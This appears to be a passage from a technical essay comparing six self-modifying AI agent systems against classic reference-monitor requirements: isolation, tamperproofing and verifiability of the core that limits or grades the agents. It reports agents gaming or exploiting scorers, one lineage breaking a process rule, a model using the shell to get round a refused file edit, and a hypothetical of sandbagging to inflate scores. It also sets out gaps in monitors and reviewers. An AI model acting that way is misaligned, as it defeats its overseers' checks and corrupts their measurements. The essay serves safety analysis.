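Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) use Lean differently in *L3M*. They wrote the agent's harness in Lean, and the agent extends the harness by writing Lean programs that become new tools. The agent can also edit its own copy of its instructions and its rules for reacting to events.

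Antahkarana, the runtime used as a case study in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026), gives the agent the least freedom. Its first self-improving version could change only policy rules, such as a list of blocked actions or the level of risk that triggers a warning. A later version can also adopt new ways of solving problems.

Some self-modifying agents have no separate core. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Gödel Agent, which works by monkey patching, or replacing functions inside a running program. It could replace a checker in the same process just as easily.

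### What protects the fixed part

The Infinity Machine runs every agent and every scorer in a fresh container, either on the operator's computer with Docker or on Modal, a cloud service. The agent's container has a read-only system disk and, by default, no network. It doesn't contain the hidden tests or the kernel's files, so the agent has no path through which to open them. The kernel also rejects any edit the agent proposes to the genome that would change even one byte of the kernel's own files.

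The Lean agents run in separate worker processes on a copy of the workspace, and the fixed runtime never loads their code into its process. The runtime also monitors its own files and reverts or rejects any change it detects. This is weaker than making the files impossible to write, because an altered file can have an effect before the runtime detects the change. Another rule forbids agents from starting further processes. One line of agents broke this rule with a new tool for finding useful lemmas. A descendant removed the offending code and then solved only 13 percent of its problems.

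L3M relies on a type system, the part of a programming language that rejects a program whose pieces do not fit together. A function that fetches a web page needs a network token as an input. Only one module can create such tokens, and each token lists the sites it covers. A program the agent writes must declare the kinds of effect it uses, and it does not compile if it tries to use any others. When the agent starts, the harness creates tokens only for what a person or a parent agent has granted. A new tool can therefore do only what the agent could already do.

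Eisenach and colleagues proved several properties of these checks in Lean. One concerns budgets, which L3M counts in calls to the language model. If a parent with limit $L$ lends amounts $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_k$ to its helpers and keeps $a$ available, then

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell_i + a \le L.$$

In the running example, this would stop the coding agent from enlarging its compute budget by starting helpers, though the theorem covers only one batch of loans. Eisenach and colleagues proved another theorem that bounds the authority of an agent's descendants, allowing for each helper's access to its parent's own files. Because of that access, a descendant can have more authority than the first agent's recorded grant, and they recorded a counterexample to the stronger bound that would rule this out.

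Antahkarana restricts what the agent can express. The agent proposes policy changes through a form that has no field for the code that judges them. The runtime itself determines whether a change makes the policy stricter or looser, applies stricter changes that pass its tests, and leaves the decision on looser ones to a person. Each action needs a single-use token from a central check. Soni wrote a small model of this mechanism and used a program to examine all 291 reachable states, none of which lets an action bypass the check. The program also found the violations in three deliberately broken versions of the model, which is good evidence that it would have found one in the original.

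Ouroboros depends mostly on review by language models. The owner chooses among three modes: one blocks all edits to the agent's code, one allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent, and one allows edits to those files too if they pass review. The system fingerprints each proposed change before and after the review, so the agent can't swap in something else during the review. The spending limit and the emergency stop are outside the agent's control.

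### What the changes achieved

| System | What decides on a change | Measured effect of self-modification |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A test that the new agent runs and can still edit code; its score then affects how often it becomes a parent | From 20.0 to 50.0 percent on one coding benchmark, from 14.2 to 30.7 on another |
| Lean agents | A basic test, then a score based on proofs that Lean accepts | From 12.7 to 45.1 percent of unseen problems |
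| Antahkarana | A fixed gate, with a person for looser rules | From 20 to 70 percent accuracy for a small model |
| Infinity Machine | Test scores and a cost limit, with a person for very large gains | None, because the gate rejected the only candidate |
| L3M | Lean's checks for new tools, a person for shared instructions | None reported |
| Ouroboros | A panel of language models | No comparison with and without it |

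The first two systems keep many versions that score worse than their parents, because a poor version may lead to a good one later. The Lean agents' runtime picks parents in proportion to

$$w = \frac{r\,c}{1+n},$$

where $r$ is the share of problems the agent solved, $c$ the difficulty of the problem set, and $n$ the number of children the agent already has. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a similar rule. Over 80 rounds it did better than a version in which the original agent made all the changes, and better than one that always built on the latest agent. The language model stayed the same throughout, so all of the improvement came from the code around it.

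The Lean agents' runtime also makes the problems harder as the agents improve, by retiring those that every agent in a generation has solved and replacing them under fixed rules. A comparison run with an unchanging problem set reached only 32.0 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the changing set, since the researchers tested nine agents from that run on the unseen problems and only two from the other. They also did each run only once.

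Soni's result also comes from one run. The gate accepted a strategy that the system proposed and rejected two other candidates, one that gave less accurate answers and one that made the model more confident but no more accurate. Soni lists self-grading as a limitation, since every number comes from his own tests.

The Infinity Machine's gate has evaluated one self-written change, a set of four lessons from earlier runs, such as not repeating failed searches. With these lessons, the agent scored 0.944 instead of 0.927 on one group of tasks and stayed at 1.000 on another. The kernel rejected the change because the agent cost 2.02 times as much to run, above the limit of 1.5 times. The machine produced four results that improved on published records in quantum information, all with its original genome. Ganesan says he has no evidence yet that it improves itself on these problems.

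Ouroboros scored 86.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of hard command-line tasks for agents, after its developers removed one success that came from a shortcut. Claude Code scored 83.8 percent with a different model. Razzhigaev and colleagues froze the agent's code for these tests, so the score shows that the code is good but not how much the agent's own changes improved it.

The tests of L3M measured how its restrictions affected performance. On 37 tasks from a later version of Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each, L3M completed 41.7 percent with a shell and no review, and 27.0 percent with only tools whose effects the harness could undo or had limited in advance. Preventing the agent from writing tools lowered the second figure to 24.3 percent, a difference of one task. Claude Code, with all its permission checks off, completed 59.5 percent, but its developers have tuned it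 for years, so the gap between the first two L3M configurations is a better measure of the restrictions' effect. When a second model reviewed each shell command, the success rate hardly changed, but the work took about 85 percent more model calls.

### Failures that left the core intact

In one experiment, an agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score by interfering with a check that the score depended on, without fixing the fault the check was meant to detect. It did not need to alter the archive or the program that selected parents. The check depended on something the agent could rewrite, and the closure rule is meant to expose this kind of gap.

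In The Infinity Machine, the problem was instead that agents exploited scorers that gave credit for the wrong thing. This happened four times, usually within one round. Ganesan reports that two of the hidden test sets were exploitable for a full round before he fixed them, and he traces this to the verifiers he had written as the operator. Of the 39 runs that appeared to improve on their starting solution, eight owed some or all of the gain to a faulty scorer. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden tests or escape a container, although he did not search the records systematically. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their own reports before he found it.

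A tamperproof scorer can therefore still be wrong, and having agents write the scorers did not solve this. In the Infinity Machine's autonomous mode, one agent writes a verifier, the kernel runs it on cases with known answers, and another agent tries to make it accept a false solution. These checks passed a task that gave worse solutions higher scores, because they tested only whether the verifier accepted the right objects, not whether it ranked them correctly.

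In some early benchmark runs, the Ouroboros agent inherited the operator's home directory, so its retries could leave files on the operator's real desktop. Later versions use separate folders, but Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that complete isolation needs a stronger sandbox than path-name rules provide.

### The six designs against the 1972 requirements

The ratings below are an interpretation of the published designs, not the developers' own assessments. They concern how well each system protects whatever limits or grades the agent. "Partly" means the design meets part of a requirement but leaves an important gap.

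| System | Complete mediation | Tamperproofness | Verifiability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Partly: a sandbox surrounds the agent, but inside it the agent can run any command | Partly: the search program stays fixed, but an agent interfered with a check behind its score | No: the evidence consists of benchmark runs |
| Infinity Machine | Partly: containers leave out the hidden tests, but some agents in autonomous mode have open network access | Partly: agents cannot write to the kernel, but in autonomous mode they write the verifiers it uses | No: the operator tested the kernel and kept repairing it between runs |
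| L3M | Partly: tools need tokens, but an unsandboxed shell, if someone grants one, avoids them | Partly: agents cannot widen their own grants, but nobody has proved that loading hostile Lean code is safe | Partly: theorems cover individual checks but not the whole runtime |
| Lean agents | Partly: Lean checks every claimed proof, while ordinary process isolation covers other accesses | Partly: the runtime reverts some changes only after they happen | Partly: Lean's proof checker is small, but the runtime around it has no proof |
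| Ouroboros | Partly: commits pass through a gate, but file isolation has failed | No: in one mode, reviewers can approve edits to protected files | No: the gate depends on the judgement of language models |
| Antahkarana | Partly: no action avoids the check in a small model, which is simpler than the running code | Partly: policy proposals cannot name the gate, but the gate depends on Python and its host | Partly: the exhaustive check covers the model, and tests link it to the code |

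No system fully meets any of the requirements, although several gaps would be easy to close. The Lean agents' runtime could keep its files where the workers have no write permission, and L3M's operator can refuse to grant the unsandboxed shell. The underlying operating system would be harder to address.

### The operating system under the kernel

The Infinity Machine's kernel may be short enough for one person to read, but it relies on Docker to keep agents away from the hidden tests. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that Linux sandboxes use namespaces, which give a process its own restricted view of files, processes and networks, and control groups, which limit its resources. The Linux kernel implements both, so every container on a machine shares that kernel and its tens of millions of lines of code. A flaw in the Linux kernel can expose the hidden tests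 even if Ganesan's code has none. Docker also normally starts containers with runc, one of the programs in which Anthropic's models found a flaw. Moving the containers to Modal takes them off the operator's computer but adds Modal's software to the trusted computing base.

L3M's developers give the most explicit list of the code they trust, which includes Lean's own kernel and compiler, six small C files, the version-control program Git, and the Linux kernel. One theorem states that a file tool cannot name a path outside the agent's folders, but it covers only the text of the path, so the guarantee also depends on Linux opening the right file. Eisenach and colleagues say they have argued, but not proved, that the separate checks together provide full confinement.

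The other systems also run on ordinary hosts. The Lean agents' workers share a server with the runtime that grades them, and Antahkarana is a Python package exposed to the weaknesses of whatever machine it runs on. Ouroboros's supervisor can stop the agent only if the operating system keeps the agent from stopping or replacing the supervisor first. None of the six adds a hardware boundary between the agent and the core, and all depend on the host to use the processor's protection features correctly.

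This matters less for the experiments in these papers than for a long-lived, capable agent. Most of the agents were trying to raise a score within hours or days, and a faulty scorer was a much easier target than Linux. As developers improve the scorers, attacking the host becomes relatively more attractive.

### Review as a protection

Reviewing changes does not make a core tamperproof in Anderson's sense, because a reviewed change still alters the mechanism. In Ouroboros's most permissive mode, the agent can alter the files that govern it if other language models approve the change, and their approval is the only assurance that the new version is sound.

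Hope has made 1,085 commits to its own code, and reviewers recently blocked 63.5 percent of its attempts. This high rate suggests that the reviewers do not approve changes automatically. It does not measure how many harmful edits got past them, and nobody has an independent count. Razzhigaev and colleagues warn that the reviewers may share blind spots with the agent. In the cheaper of two review settings, no reviewer reads the whole codebase, so a change that looks harmless by itself could disable a check elsewhere.

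In the stricter modes, a simpler guard blocks ordinary writing tools from changing the protected files. But the agent may have another way to change them. Gemini CLI's model, for example, used the shell after its file tool rejected the operation. The external spending limit is closer to what Anderson asked for, because the agent has no tool for raising it.

An operator who updates the coding agent's trusted core from outside also relies on judgement, but the running core never accepts the update from the agent. L3M's developers recommend a similar division for work on their own harness. The compiler rejects a change that breaks one of the harness's theorems but not one that weakens the theorem itself, so they want someone other than the agent to hold the theorem statements and the tests.

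### A proof checker as the judge

The Lean agents come closest to the 1972 reference monitor idea in how they accept results. The fixed runtime supplies the theorem, the agent returns a proof, and Lean rechecks it without relying on the agent's own report of success. The runtime rejects commands that would let an agent skip a step or substitute another theorem. As with the xv6 proofs, the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so it avoids a reviewer's blind spots.

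This holds for proofs, but Lean does not decide whether a new agent is better than the last. That still comes from counting solved problems, and scores on the unseen problems fell as well as rose over the 15 generations. An agent could also distort the scores by failing on purpose. After each change to the problem set, the runtime tests the best agent again and updates the difficulty factor:

$$c_{t+1} = c_t \cdot \frac{r_t}{\max(r_{t+1},\,0.1)}.$$

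If that agent solves 40 percent of the old set and 32 percent of the new one, the factor rises by 25 percent. If it deliberately solved only 10 percent of the new set, the factor would quadruple, and its descendants would look much better than older agents. There is no evidence that any agent did this, but a proof checker could not detect it if one did.

Checking a proof can also endanger the machine that checks it. L3M forbids agents to use tactics (Lean's small programs for building proofs) in the tools they write, because processing such code can run other code before anything checks the result. A proof agent needs tactics, so the process that checks its proofs should run in its own sandbox.

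Few tasks have a checker like Lean, because the whole task must be stated precisely and a correct answer must come with evidence that a program can check. Mathematics meets both conditions, and some of the Infinity Machine's problems nearly do. In one, an agent found a shorter circuit for preparing a particular quantum state, and a program confirmed by exact calculation that the circuit produces that state.

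Parts of the coding agent's work could qualify too. The operator could ask for a sorting function with a proof that it always returns the same items in sorted order. But most programming requests are more like making a web page easier to use or finding out why a customer's report looks wrong. Nobody can specify those completely, so the operator has to rely on tests.

### No known agent on a verified kernel

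None of the six systems runs on a formally verified kernel, and a search of the literature up to late 2026 found no other published self-modifying agent that does.

The closest work either runs above the operating system or is still a design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes what may be the first formally verified harness for a language-model agent. Its Lean-checked theorems cover the interpreter that calls the model and tracks information flow, but not the operating system below. *Agent libOS* (2026) applies capabilities to self-evolving agents, also in a runtime above the operating system. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes an operating system for agents, with a minimal "Ghost Kernel" that handles only isolation, scheduling and measurement of the software it starts. It cites seL4 as evidence that such isolation is provable, but seL4's proof does not cover the Ghost Kernel.

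There are considerable practical obstacles to using seL4 for these agents. They use Python, Git, compilers and containers, which all rely on Linux, and seL4's proofs don't cover multicore servers or the hardware that confines graphics processors. A developer could still keep most of those tools by running Linux as a guest on seL4. The agent and the scorer could each have their own Linux guest on one core of a 64-bit Arm machine. The private tests would be in the scorer's guest, and a flaw in the agent's copy of Linux would expose only what the agent's guest can already reach.
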